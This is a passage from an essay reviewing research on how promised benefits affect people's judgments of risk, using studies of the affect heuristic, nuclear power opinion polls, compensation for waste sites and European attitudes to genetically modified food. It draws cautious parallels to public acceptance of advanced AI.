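The explanation may also lie in how people interpret the words. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", in which case they are answering nearly the same question twice. Or they may subtract the benefit from the risk before answering, like the patient who called an operation "not very risky". Either way, a person's risk rating could drop from 7 to 6 even though they expect as many accidents as before.

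These explanations lead to different predictions about AI. If the effect comes from the question's wording, a promise of cures would lower people's answers to "How risky is AI?" but not their estimate of the chance that it causes human extinction by 2100. If it comes from inference, that estimate would fall too, but a sentence explaining that more capable AI may also be more dangerous could correct it. The sentence might do little for people relying on a feeling, unless it also made AI less appealing to them. A researcher could test these predictions by asking participants for the probability of extinction, measuring how much they like AI before and after the promise, and showing the extra sentence to half of them.

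The evidence on feelings is thin. Efendić and colleagues asked their American participants how pleasant they felt at that moment, and the inverse relationship was slightly stronger among those in a better mood. But this question measured general mood, not feelings about natural gas, and earlier researchers had found a stronger relationship among people in a bad mood.

In a different experiment, *How do People Judge Risk?* (Efendić, 2021) compared how feelings and memory affect judged risk. The 143 American participants judged 11 causes of death, such as stomach cancer and homicide. For each cause, Efendić asked them to recall either two or eight people in their social circle who had died of it, and showed some of them an unpleasant picture, such as a cancerous stomach lining. Asking people to recall eight deaths rather than two raised their estimates of how many Americans die of the cause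 each year, and affected their judgements more than the pictures did.

The comparison was not a fair one, though, because the pictures moved people's feelings by only about one point, from 18.5 to 17.4 on a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant). Participants also failed to think of anyone in about 63 per cent of cases. Still, if people normally judge a danger partly by the victims they know of, as the result suggests, they have to judge catastrophic AI risk by other means, because nobody has died in an AI takeover. That may leave more room for feelings, or for scenes from films, to influence their judgement.

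In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) tested whether the inverse relationship arises because people who rate both risk and benefit try to be consistent. Among about 600 young Swedish adults judging 64 activities, some rated only risk, others only benefit, and others both. The correlation across the activities' average ratings was −0.86 when different people gave the two ratings and −0.85 when the same people gave both, so a wish to be consistent was not the cause.

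Skagerlund and colleagues take this as support for the affect heuristic. But their list ranged from taking ecstasy to reading a book, and an accurate judge would also rate ecstasy as riskier and less beneficial than reading. When they looked only at recreational activities, the correlation was −0.35. The choice of activities can therefore produce much of an inverse relationship between averages, even if nobody relies on feelings. The experiments with texts avoid this problem because they follow the same people's ratings of the same technology.

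### Whether careful thinkers are less affected

If the inverse relationship comes from quick feelings, it should be weaker in people who tend to check their first answer. In a second study, Skagerlund and colleagues tested this tendency in 41 Swedish students, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

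Students who scored higher on these puzzles showed a weaker inverse relationship between their own risk and benefit ratings. The correlation between puzzle score and the weakness of this relationship was 0.44, or 0.32 after controlling for general intelligence. With only 41 students and many other tests, the second correlation was barely statistically significant. Skagerlund and colleagues call the study exploratory and advise caution.

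A much larger survey found nearly the opposite. Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021), in *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, asked 3,228 Swedes about the harms and benefits of vaccination, pesticides, food additives and two uses of gene technology. They also measured need for cognition, or how much people say they enjoy thinking, and expected the inverse relationship to be weakest among those with the highest scores. Among the 635 people with high scores, the correlation between harm and benefit to humans ranged from −0.39 for pesticides to −0.60 for vaccination. Among the 500 with low scores, all the correlations were positive, from 0.34 to 0.44.

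The positive correlations among the low scorers may partly reflect inattention. Their average ratings for every harm and every benefit of all five technologies fell between 6.4 and 7.5 on an 11-point scale, as one would expect if people ticked similar numbers down the page. People who answer this way would also tend to end up in this group, because the need-for-cognition scale has 30 statements, each scored from 1 to 5, and the scoring is reversed for 18 of them. Someone who ticks 4 for every statement gets a total of 84, just low enough to count as a low scorer.

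The inverse relationship between judged risk and benefit is harder to dismiss when it appears among people who enjoy thinking. Sleboda and Lagerkvist suggest motivated reasoning as an explanation, in which people use their reasoning skills to defend what they already believe. Someone who already favours vaccines may be good at finding reasons to think them both useful and harmless. It is also possible that people who have thought about vaccines have correctly concluded that vaccines do much good and little harm.

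The same survey gives some reason to doubt that feelings are the whole explanation. Alhakami and Slovic found that people who felt neutral about an activity gave it more similar ratings for risk and benefit than people who liked or disliked it. Sleboda and Lagerkvist found that people who enjoyed thinking gave very different ratings for harm and benefit even when their attitude was neutral. But they measured attitude with a single question, which is a rough substitute for measuring feeling.

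People who think hard about AI may therefore be as inclined as anyone else to see it as either useful and safe or useless and dangerous. The two Swedish studies don't show whether a promise of cures would lower these people's judged risk less than other people's, because both teams only asked for opinions people already held. To test this, a researcher would have to measure people's thinking habits and then give them the promise to read.

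## Nuclear power: large promises, accidents and reluctant acceptance

Participants in the experiments on nuclear power gave their second ratings minutes after reading a short text. The industry's history is a much longer but less controlled test. American leaders made large promises about atomic energy in the 1950s, and the public has since seen decades of operation and three major accidents.

US President Dwight Eisenhower began his *"Atoms for Peace" Address Before the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1953) by describing the danger of nuclear weapons. He said that the United States had set off 42 test explosions, that its stockpile was many times more powerful than all the bombs and shells of the Second World War, and that no defence system could guarantee a city's safety. He then proposed an international agency that would collect uranium from governments' stockpiles and use it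 for farming, medicine and electricity supply. He wanted to hasten the day when "fear of the atom" would begin to disappear.

This promise was partly about reducing the danger of war that Eisenhower had described, since uranium in the agency's store could not go into bombs. But he did not mention reactor accidents or radioactive waste, so a listener could learn a lot about atomic bombs and nothing about what might go wrong at a power station.

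Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, went further in a speech to science writers in 1954. He expected the next generation to have "electrical energy too cheap to meter", to be free of great famines, and to live far longer as scientists came to understand ageing. Unmetered electricity never arrived, but the Atlantic Council (2018), a think tank, judged that much of the wider forecast had come true, with better health, faster travel and no famines like those of Strauss's day.

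Strauss's defenders argue that he was thinking of fusion, which the commission was then researching in secret, not fission, the process used in every commercial reactor. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian Thomas Wellock finds no support for this in Strauss's papers. The staff's suggestions for the speech were about the existing reactor programme. When reporters asked Strauss a few days later about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for reactors, he repeated the forecast and said it might come true soon. When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect.

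Wellock concludes that Strauss was referring to fission but speaking for himself. Strauss had told the science writers that a serious government body should not make predictions, but that he felt free to make them as an individual. Few people remembered the distinction. In 2003 the chairman of the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade group, still complained that the phrase had plagued the industry.

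Electricity companies disliked the promise of cheap nuclear electricity from the start. The president of one, Cleveland Electric Illuminating, called it "a myth" because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. If fuel accounted for $20 of a hypothetical $100 bill, a customer whose fuel was free would still pay $80 for the power station, the wires and the staff.

### Accidents, costs and the polls

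It is hard to tell whether these promises won anyone over, because the longest poll series available start too late. Ann Bisconti, a pollster who also advises on how to strengthen support for nuclear energy, gives figures from 1983 onwards in her *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (2026), and Gallup first asked its question in 1994. However, the League of Women Voters members in the 1978 study ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item on their list, 25 years after Eisenhower's speech and before any of the three famous accidents. This suggests that, at least among them, fear of the atom had persisted without a disaster at a power station.

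In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to the Washington Examiner's *Support for nuclear power surges amid electricity price hikes*, support for nuclear energy plummeted and the country gave up its goal of building many more plants. The accident can't be the whole reason, because American utilities had begun cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, when construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected.

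The later accidents, at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, are easier to set against opinion. The table shows some of the readings in Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*

| Year | Americans' view of nuclear energy | Time since the last of the three accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 57% in favour, 37% against | 8 years |
| 2001 | Evenly divided | 15 years |
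| 2010 | 62% in favour, the highest on record | 24 years |
| 2016 | Majority against, the only time | 5 years |
| 2023 | 55% in favour | 12 years |
| 2025 | 61% in favour, 35% against | 14 years |

Gallup suggests that the 2016 reading reflects low gas prices, which gave people less reason to want another source of energy. This is a guess made after the event, though a plausible one. A delayed reaction to Fukushima seems less likely, because supporters outnumbered opponents in every reading from 2004 to 2015, including the first four years after the accident, when one would expect the reaction to be strongest. If Gallup is right, Americans turned against nuclear power when they needed it less.

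An annual poll can miss a drop that lasts a few months. In Britain, opposition to nuclear power had been falling since the start of the century, but support dipped after Fukushima. Chernobyl and Fukushima were also both far from the United States, so these figures are weak evidence of how people react to an accident nearby. In Bisconti's polls, support rose from about half in 1983 to about three-quarters in 2026, a period that includes both accidents.

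The effect of broken promises about cost is even harder to find in the polls. When Bisconti asked 1,016 Americans in May 2026 for the main reasons behind their opinion, opponents mostly mentioned safety, followed by waste, accidents and radiation. Supporters still gave low cost as one of their main reasons, more than 70 years after Strauss's speech.

Cost overruns may matter more to the companies that build reactors than to the public, and when companies stop building, the public has fewer new plants to argue about. Budzier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage*, analysed the cost and schedule records of 194 new nuclear plants, so it should be possible to compare overruns with local opinion. The effects of overruns and accidents would still be difficult to separate completely, because regulators may demand costly changes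 to half-built plants after an accident.

### Accepting nuclear power without liking it

In the 2000s British ministers began to present nuclear power as a remedy for climate change, because reactors emit little carbon dioxide. Researchers could then see what happened when a technology that many people disliked gained a new benefit.

Nick Pidgeon, a psychologist who studies public attitudes to risk, led a survey of 1,491 people across Britain in the autumn of 2005. Ipsos' *Attitudes Towards Nuclear Energy And Climate Change* reports that only 9 per cent wanted more nuclear power stations, while 34 per cent wanted the existing ones replaced. Another 34 per cent did not want them replaced when they wore out, and 15 per cent wanted them all closed immediately. In total, 43 per cent favoured keeping or expanding nuclear power and 49 per cent favoured ending it, immediately or eventually. Yet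 54 per cent said they would be willing to accept new stations if this would help to tackle climate change.

Few of them had come to favour nuclear power itself. In the same survey, 78 per cent thought promoting renewable energy was a better way to tackle climate change, and 76 per cent said the same of using less energy. *Climate change or nuclear power-No thanks!* (Pidgeon, Lorenzoni and Poortinga, 2008) reports that people saw both climate change and nuclear power as problematic risks. It describes the result as reluctant acceptance, meaning that people support a technology they dislike, because the alternatives seem worse. Karen Bickerstaff and colleagues used the same term that year for people who softened their position when a discussion set nuclear power beside climate change.

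Hardly anyone preferred a reactor to a wind farm, but a hotter climate and too little electricity seemed worse than nuclear power. Of the respondents, 48 per cent agreed that the country needed nuclear power because renewables alone could not meet its needs. People tolerated nuclear power in the strict sense, because they still judged the risk to be serious.

However, the question behind the 54 per cent figure asked people to suppose that new stations would help, and someone who doubts this can still agree that they would accept stations that did. Some of the acceptance may also have been resignation. In the same survey, 62 per cent said it didn't matter what the public thought, because the stations would be built anyway. Later events gave this view some support. In 2007 the High Court ruled that the government's first consultation on nuclear power had been misleading and unfair, and the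 new prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced while the second was still open that Britain would continue with nuclear power.

In a later survey of 1,822 people in Britain, support for nuclear power depended on how the question was worded. *Nuclear power, climate change and energy security* (Corner, Venables and colleagues, 2011) found that people who worried more about climate change were generally less likely to favour nuclear power. But they were more likely to say they would support it under certain conditions when the question also let them say they disliked it. An ordinary for-or-against question would have counted many of these people as opponents.

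Surveys like these can't show that the climate argument caused anyone to accept nuclear power. Jones, Eiser and Gamble (2012), in *Assessing the impact of framing on the comparative favourability of nuclear power*, tested this with texts based on the government's consultation handouts. In their first experiment, 100 students at the University of Sheffield read about climate change, energy security, nuclear waste or how a nuclear power station works. Each student then used sliders to divide Britain's electricity supply among coal, gas, nuclear power, renewables and imports, with no source allowed more than 50 per cent. The sliders started at the actual British mix, with nuclear power at 18 per cent and renewables at 4.

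Students who had read about climate change gave nuclear power a larger share than those who had read the neutral text. Yet they were no more convinced that it could help with climate change, and they were more worried about its safety (3.08 against 2.60 on a four-point scale). Jones and colleagues suggest that these students mainly wanted to burn less coal and gas, and used nuclear power to fill the gap because they had already used a lot of renewables.

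In the first experiment, tolerance for nuclear power rose along with concern about its risk, but two later experiments did not reproduce the rise in tolerance. The second experiment, with 120 people and all five sliders starting at 20 per cent, found no significant increase in nuclear power after the climate text. People who read the text used less coal and more renewables instead. The third, with 178 volunteers from a national survey, found no increase either. The higher worry about safety in the first experiment was only just statistically significant, so it may also have been due to chance.

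In all three experiments, people gave nuclear power between about 20 and 24 per cent of the supply, whatever they had read. The figure means little, because an equal split among five sources would give each 20 per cent. But the experiments suggest that ministers could not raise acceptance just by repeating the climate argument, which many Britons may already have heard and made up their minds about. The most likely conclusion from the experiments and surveys together is that a new benefit gave people a reason to tolerate nuclear power if nothing better was available, but they chose a better option when they were offered one.

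### Paying people to accept a risk

Besides the electricity and cooler climate that nuclear power itself offers, a government can offer people money to accept it. The Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee studied this in places where the government might store nuclear waste, and published the results in 1997. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), an article on the study, gives the figures. In one survey of 305 residents, 50.8 per cent were willing to have the waste site in their community, but only 24.6 per cent were willing when the question included compensation. The amount offered, up to $8,700 per person, made no difference. In another survey, of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent with compensation.

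Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argued that the money had crowded out civic duty. A resident may dislike the idea of a waste site but accept it because the country has to put its waste somewhere and refusing would only push it onto another village. An offer of money turns this into a commercial decision, and the resident may well decide that the payment isn't worth the risk. Accepting also stops being a public-spirited act once there is a fee for it. The payment adds a financial reason to agree but weakens the civic one, and acceptance falls if the second effect is larger.

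A simpler explanation is that people take a large payment as a sign of a large danger. If so, the offer raised the risk residents perceived, and civic duty isn't needed to explain the result. This is plausible because interviewers asked the same people the question first without money and then with it, and the change may have made them suspicious. The question was also hypothetical, and residents might have behaved differently if offered real money.

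Simora (2017), in *The Effect of Financial Compensation on the Acceptance of Power Lines*, avoided the problem of asking the same people twice by randomly dividing German respondents into groups and asking each person once how they would vote on a new power line in their neighbourhood. Without any offer, 66.8 per cent were in favour. Support was 62.0 per cent among those whose households would receive €100 a year, 61.4 per cent at €250 and 64.4 per cent at €500. The €500 result was not significantly different from the result with no offer. Payments to the community for nature conservation had no significant effect at any level.

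Small payments to households reduced acceptance by about 5 percentage points, compared with 26 in the larger Swiss survey. Power lines frighten people less than nuclear waste does, which may account for some of the gap. Simora mentions crowding out and the possibility that people take payment as a sign of harm, but doesn't claim to know the mechanism.

*Public Attitudes Toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (1990) reports a survey of 1,001 residents of the state, where the US federal government wanted to bury its most radioactive waste. Rebates of $1,000, $3,000 or $5,000 a year for 20 years did not increase opposition, but they did not significantly reduce it either. Willingness to accept the site depended on how serious people thought the risk was, especially to future generations, and this depended partly on whether they trusted the Department of Energy to manage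 it.

The Swiss researchers thought that residents did consider their own interests. *Fair siting procedures* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1996) found that willingness to accept a waste site depended largely on the economic effects people expected and their estimates of the risk, and that the fairness of the procedure also mattered. An earlier article, *Panik, Protest und Paralyse* (Oberholzer-Gee, Frey and colleagues, 1995), reported that people disliked procedures with elements of an auction and widely approved of giving the affected community the authority to decide. A village that would turn down payment for hosting a site might therefore accept one if it had the right to refuse.

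### Support in 2025 and 2026

American support for nuclear energy is at or near its highest level in both the Gallup and Bisconti polls. Gallup found 61 per cent in favour in March 2025, one point below its record, and Bisconti found 77 per cent in May 2026, equal to her record. The gap is probably due in part to method, since Bisconti's survey does not offer a "no opinion" option. Only 30 per cent of her respondents were strongly in favour, so most supporters favoured nuclear energy "somewhat".

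Americans also still prefer solar and wind power. In Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), a record 46 per cent wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, but 66 per cent wanted more on solar and 55 per cent more on wind. More people opposed a nuclear plant in their own area (53 per cent) than favoured one (45 per cent), though opposition was down from 63 per cent in 2001. Gallup also found that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area, but people can object to its noise or electricity use, so this figure does not measure fear of AI.

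Bisconti thinks support for nuclear power rises when people worry about energy. In her survey, 44 per cent of those who called energy a very serious problem strongly favoured nuclear power, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. Gallup's trend doesn't fit this well, because the share of Americans who worried a great deal about energy fell from 47 per cent in 2022 to 35 per cent in 2025, while support for nuclear energy rose.

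She also tried twice in her surveys to change people's minds. In 2025 she showed respondents a graph in which nuclear power ran at full output much more of the time than other clean energy sources. Strong support rose from 29 to 44 per cent, and opposition fell from 28 to 15 per cent. In 2026 she instead showed respondents eight statements, four about benefits and four about safety. They rated the statements highly, but strong support rose only from 30 to 33 per cent.

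One of her explanations is that the safety statements reminded people of danger, and she advises communicators not to lead with safety. If she is right, the graph worked partly by not drawing attention to the danger. But the two surveys differed in several ways, including the use of a graph, and neither had a comparison group that saw nothing. Respondents also answered the same question again right after seeing the material, when many could guess what answer the pollster wanted.

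### What carries over to AI

Like British ministers in the 2000s, a frontier AI developer has a technology that worries people and a benefit that might outweigh the worry. If the British pattern holds, a promise of cures could raise support for AI development while leaving people as afraid of it as before. That support would also depend on the promised benefit. Just as the 54 per cent who would accept new reactors to help the climate had not agreed to reactors that didn't help, people who accept a risk from AI for a cancer cure have not agreed to take the same risk for a better chatbot.

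Nuclear power had close substitutes. Wind turbines also produce electricity, so people could accept the benefit and still ask for it from another source. Someone with a fatal disease may have no source of a cure other than advanced AI, but there may be less dangerous ways to get one, such as using AI systems built only for medical research or waiting some years for developers who take more care. A poll that offers a choice between advanced AI and no cures leaves out these safer routes, which are the closest equivalent to renewables. In Britain, 78 per cent of people thought renewables were a better way to tackle climate change than nuclear power.

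The Swiss surveys are more relevant to promises of money, such as a government promising every household a share of AI companies' profits, than to promises of cures. Such a payment might make people wonder what it was compensating them for. It would also differ from compensation for a waste site, which a safe majority pays to a few exposed villages, because an AI catastrophe would threaten everyone.

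People formed their views of nuclear power while reactors were running and sometimes failing. Engineers could study what went wrong at Three Mile Island, and the public could see that most of the world carried on even after Chernobyl, terrible as it was. Americans who favour nuclear energy today can judge it by that record. Years without an AI catastrophe would come mostly from systems less capable than the ones people are worried about, so it would be a mistake to expect public fear of AI to fade in the same way and to treat the fading as a sign of safety.

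## Biotechnology: who gains, and who is trusted

Nuclear power stations all offer the same main benefit, electricity, but genetic engineering offers very different ones, so researchers can compare how people react to each. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and splice it into the DNA of another, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Drug companies used the technique to make insulin for people with diabetes, and seed companies used it to make crops that survive weedkiller. Europeans largely accepted the medicines but refused the food.

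### From Asilomar to insulin

Biologists working on recombinant DNA were the first to warn about it. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected, and in July 1974 he and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest kinds of work.

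In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. They had almost no data on the danger, so they ranked experiments by how bad an escape might be. They agreed to resume most work, with sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria for the riskier experiments, and to postpone a few experiments. The public had little part in the decision.

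Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a say the following year, when Harvard planned a laboratory for moderately risky experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings in June and July 1976, and the city council called for a temporary halt. The city gave the question to a board of eight residents, none of whom worked in the field. They listened to scientists on both sides for months, and in January 1977 they recommended that the research go ahead with stricter safeguards than the federal government required. The council wrote the safeguards into law in February.

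The board wrote that neither knowledge nor its potential benefits could justify exposing the public to a risk unless informed citizens were willing to accept it. This is close to HSE's idea of tolerating a risk. The residents had only forecasts of medical benefits, but they could attach conditions to their consent, which poll respondents can't do. Still, eight people in a university city are not a representative sample of the public, and some may simply have concluded that the danger was small.

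Genentech and its collaborators made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it for sale in 1982. Until then, people with diabetes had injected insulin from pigs and cattle. By 1982, laboratories had worked with recombinant DNA for years without starting an epidemic, and the federal government had relaxed its rules for this research. People may have accepted engineered medicines because of this safety record as well as the medicines' usefulness.

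### Medicines and food in the polls

Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, reports on the 1999 Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. Interviewers asked 16,082 people whether each of seven uses of biotechnology was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether they would encourage it.

Three patterns of answers were common. "Supporters" thought a use was useful, moral and not risky, and wanted to encourage it. "Risk tolerant supporters" gave the same answers except that they thought the use was risky. "Opponents" thought the use was useless, risky and immoral, and did not want to encourage it. The table gives percentages of the people who fitted one of these patterns.

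| Use | Supporters, 1999 | Risk-tolerant supporters, 1999 | Opponents, 1999 | Opponents, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 51 | 41 | 8 | 7 |
| Medicines | 40 | 47 | 13 | 9 |
| Crops | 34 | 33 | 34 | 21 |
| Food | 22 | 25 | 53 | 39 |

Of the people in the table who thought engineered medicines were risky, 78 per cent still supported them. The equivalent figure for food was 32 per cent. Many Europeans who supported the medicines were therefore tolerating a risk they recognised.

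The 1999 percentages leave out roughly half the sample, from 45 per cent for genetic testing to 55 per cent for crops and food, because many people skipped a question or gave some other combination of answers. The comparison is also affected by the descriptions interviewers read out, which gave insulin for diabetics as an example of a medicine but described genetically modified (GM) food as higher in protein, longer-lasting or different in taste. Respondents were therefore comparing a proven treatment with small improvements to food. These examples reasonably reflected what each industry offered in 1999, but the answers don't show how people would have judged a food with a benefit as large as insulin's.

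### Did people refuse GM food because it was no use to them?

*GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004) argues that people opposed GM food mainly because it offered consumers no benefit. People who see no point in a product have no reason to take even a small risk for it. Many experts had thought the benefits were obvious and blamed opposition on exaggerated fears, but in group discussions across ten European countries, people had asked why anyone should modify food when the shops were already full of it.

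To test this idea, Gaskell and colleagues sorted people into four groups by their responses to two statements in the 1999 survey: that GM food will benefit many people, and that it poses no risk to future generations.

| Group | Sees a benefit | Sees a risk | Share of respondents | Would encourage GM food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | No | Yes | 62% | 17% |
| Trade-off | Yes | Yes | 18% | 52% |
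| Relaxed | Yes | No | 14% | 81% |
| Uninterested | No | No | 6% | 27% |

Members of the sceptical group saw a risk as well as no benefit, so comparing groups is more informative than looking at the size of that group alone. Support among people who saw both a risk and a benefit was 35 percentage points higher than among those who saw only a risk, and 29 points lower than among those who saw only a benefit. The uninterested group saw neither, and only 27 per cent of them would encourage GM food. Gaskell and colleagues dropped this group from the rest of their analysis because they suspected its members had no real opinion, but the low figure is what we would expect if their argument is right.

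Gaskell and colleagues also found that perceived risk made less difference to support among people who saw no benefit in GM food. Among people who strongly agreed that it had benefits, those who saw the most risk scored about 0.7 points lower on support than those who saw the least. Among people who saw no benefit, the gap was about 0.3 points. The researchers suggest that sceptics first ask whether GM food is useful and, once they decide it isn't, give little thought to the risk.

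But this effect is very small. Adding it to the statistical model raised the explained share of the variation in support from 27.0 to 27.3 per cent. The effect may also arise simply because people who see no benefit already give so little support that fear can hardly reduce it further.

The 62 per cent figure probably overstates how widespread scepticism was, since it excludes everyone who answered "neutral" or "don't know". When interviewers asked simply whether GM food was useful, 46 per cent of Europeans agreed, compared with 69 per cent of Americans. Gaskell and colleagues think this gap may be one of the more important reasons Americans were less hostile to GM food.

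Later evidence is less favourable to their argument. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010), written by a team Gaskell led, found 27 per cent of people in favour of GM food and 57 per cent against. This time the best predictor of support was whether people thought GM food was safe, and perceived benefit was a much weaker one. The questions differed from those of 1999, and opinions may also have changed.

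Bearth and Siegrist (2016), in *Are risk or benefit perceptions more important for public acceptance*, combined 26 studies of new food technologies to try to answer that question. They found that the correlations between judged risk, judged benefit and acceptance varied widely across studies. A result for GM crops may therefore not hold for other food technologies, and it is an even weaker guide to AI.

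Some individual studies do suggest that perceived benefit matters more than perceived risk. *Social acceptance of genetic engineering technology*, which covers engineered farm animals, found that perceived benefit had the greatest effect on acceptance, though perceived risk and trust also mattered. An Italian study, *Consumer Awareness and Acceptance of Biotechnological Solutions for Gluten-Free Products*, compared its 2020 results with those of a 2003 survey. Italians had come to see genetic engineering as more useful and more morally acceptable, but they thought it just as risky as before. Tolerance seems to have risen without a fall in perceived risk, although the two surveys questioned different people in different ways.

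All of these results are correlations, so they can't show that seeing a benefit caused anyone to accept a technology. Some people may deny that GM food has benefits because they already dislike it, as the affect heuristic would predict.

### Mad cows, missing labels and supermarkets

Europeans may also have refused GM food because they had lost trust in those who regulated what they ate. In March 1996, after years of reassurance, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". The first shipments of GM soya reached Europe later that year. Gaskell suggests that BSE and other food scares had made people more sensitive about their food.

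The timing fits, and BSE may have damaged trust across Europe, but it can't explain why some countries were so much more hostile to GM food than others. Britain had by far the most cases of BSE, yet 37 per cent of Britons with an opinion supported GM food in 1999, compared with 26 per cent of Austrians and 21 per cent of Greeks.

Labelling is a stronger candidate. American exporters mixed GM soya with ordinary soya, so shoppers who wanted to avoid GM soya often couldn't. Gaskell considers this denial of choice the crucial concern. British supermarkets had been selling a GM tomato purée since early 1996. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and it sold well for about two years. Its buyers had both a choice and a benefit, so its success doesn't show which mattered more.

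Many people also had moral objections. In the 1999 survey, 90 per cent of people who opposed GM food agreed that it threatened the natural order, but so did half of those who supported it. Gaskell and colleagues modelled support for all seven uses of biotechnology and found that moral acceptability and usefulness each predicted support much better than perceived risk did.

The survey for the European Commission found that 55 per cent of people supported making apples resistant to disease with genes from other apples or from plants that can breed with apples, while 33 per cent supported using genes from unrelated species. Both methods offer growers much the same benefit, so people were responding to something else, such as how natural or safe each method seemed.

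However, moral objections don't explain why Europe in particular refused GM food. Frewer's *Public Perceptions of Agri-food Applications of Genetic Modification* combined results from 70 articles and found that moral concern was higher in North America and Asia than in Europe, while Europeans saw more risk and less benefit.

Campaigners and retailers also had an effect. A small British supermarket chain, whose chief executive was a member of Greenpeace, removed GM ingredients from its products. According to Gaskell, other supermarkets followed mainly to protect their competitive position, not because they thought the food was unsafe. But some shoppers took this as confirmation of their fears. One told researchers, "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us."

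Several of these explanations are probably true. GM food offered European shoppers so little that even a mild worry about safety, nature or being misled was reason enough to refuse it. A person with diabetes who felt the same unease about engineered insulin had more to lose by refusing it.

### Golden rice

Supporters of GM food could point to a much larger benefit. In 2000 the biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced that they and their colleagues had engineered rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many children in poor countries. That summer *Time* put the yellow grains, known as golden rice, on its cover and suggested that they could save a million children a year.

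The first version of golden rice contained too little beta-carotene to do much good, and researchers announced a far richer one in 2005. They then had to breed it into varieties that farmers wanted to grow, and one candidate did badly in field trials. The Philippines approved golden rice for commercial planting in 2021, but a Philippine court revoked the permit in 2024 after opponents challenged its safety. Supporters blame the delay on activists and excessive regulation, critics blame it on the rice itself, and both explanations are partly right.

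Golden rice was meant to help people in poor countries, but the industry needed to persuade shoppers in rich ones. A shopper in Paris could believe everything about the rice and still see no reason to eat American soya altered to survive weedkiller. Gaskell found that many people in the West did not find the argument about feeding poor countries very credible. Golden rice did not win Europeans over. Between 1999 and 2010, support for GM food fell in 14 of the 15 countries that belonged to the European Union throughout that period, all except Britain.

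AI developers may face the same problem if they use the promise of a cancer cure to defend systems that mostly write code and advertising. The comparison is imperfect because many people already find AI useful, whereas European shoppers never found GM soya useful.

### How trust affects judged benefit and risk

Most people cannot check whether a gene will behave as a company expects, so they rely partly on what they think of the company. Siegrist (2000), in *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits*, tested a model of this for gene technology. In the model, people who trust the institutions using the technology judge its benefits to be higher and its risks to be lower. These two judgements determine whether they accept it, so trust affects acceptance only indirectly.

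Suppose, as an invented example, that a one-point rise in trust raises judged benefit by 0.5 points and lowers judged risk by 0.4, and that each point of benefit raises acceptance by 0.6 while each point of risk lowers it by 0.3. The rise in trust then adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 to acceptance through benefit and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 through risk, or 0.42 in total. Most of the effect of trust in this example comes from people expecting more benefit, and the rest comes from their expecting less risk.

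The 1999 survey fits the model fairly well. Gaskell and colleagues scored people's trust by whether they thought government, industry and shops were doing a good job on biotechnology. Among people who saw a benefit in GM food, each extra point of trust raised the odds of seeing no risk by about 50 per cent. Among people who saw a risk, each extra point lowered the odds of seeing no benefit by about 20 per cent.

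But people could also trust an industry because they like what it makes. In 2005 Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon compared the two accounts using three sets of British data on GM food. They concluded that trust was more an expression of whether people accepted GM food than a cause of it. If so, a company might improve its reputation without much changing public opinion of its technology.

In *Perception of Hazards*, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) had 91 participants rate 25 technologies and activities for risk, benefit, their own knowledge of each one, and their trust in the authorities managing it. For hazards participants knew little about, greater trust went with lower judged risk and higher judged benefit. For hazards they knew well, there was no significant relationship. This makes intuitive sense, because people who know a hazard well can judge it without relying on authorities. The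 inverse relationship between judged risk and benefit also weakened when Siegrist and Cvetkovich controlled for trust, so trust may account for part of it.

The finding about knowledge did not replicate in a much larger test. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) asked 1,070 people in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands the same questions about 33 hazards, including all 25 from the original study. They cite AI, pandemics and climate change as risks so complex that laypeople may rely on experts, but AI was not among the 33 hazards.

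The replication again linked trust in the authorities to judgements of risk and benefit. The effects were modest, with each standard deviation of extra trust associated with judged risk 0.16 standard deviations lower and judged benefit 0.16 higher. But trust did not matter more to people who felt they knew little. For judged risk, it mattered slightly more to people who felt they knew a lot (0.18 against 0.15), and for judged benefit there was no significant difference. Pauer and colleagues suggest that the original result may have been due to chance in a small sample, or that the internet has changed how people use experts. The replication undercuts the argument that the public must rely heavily on AI developers' word because it understands the technology so poorly.

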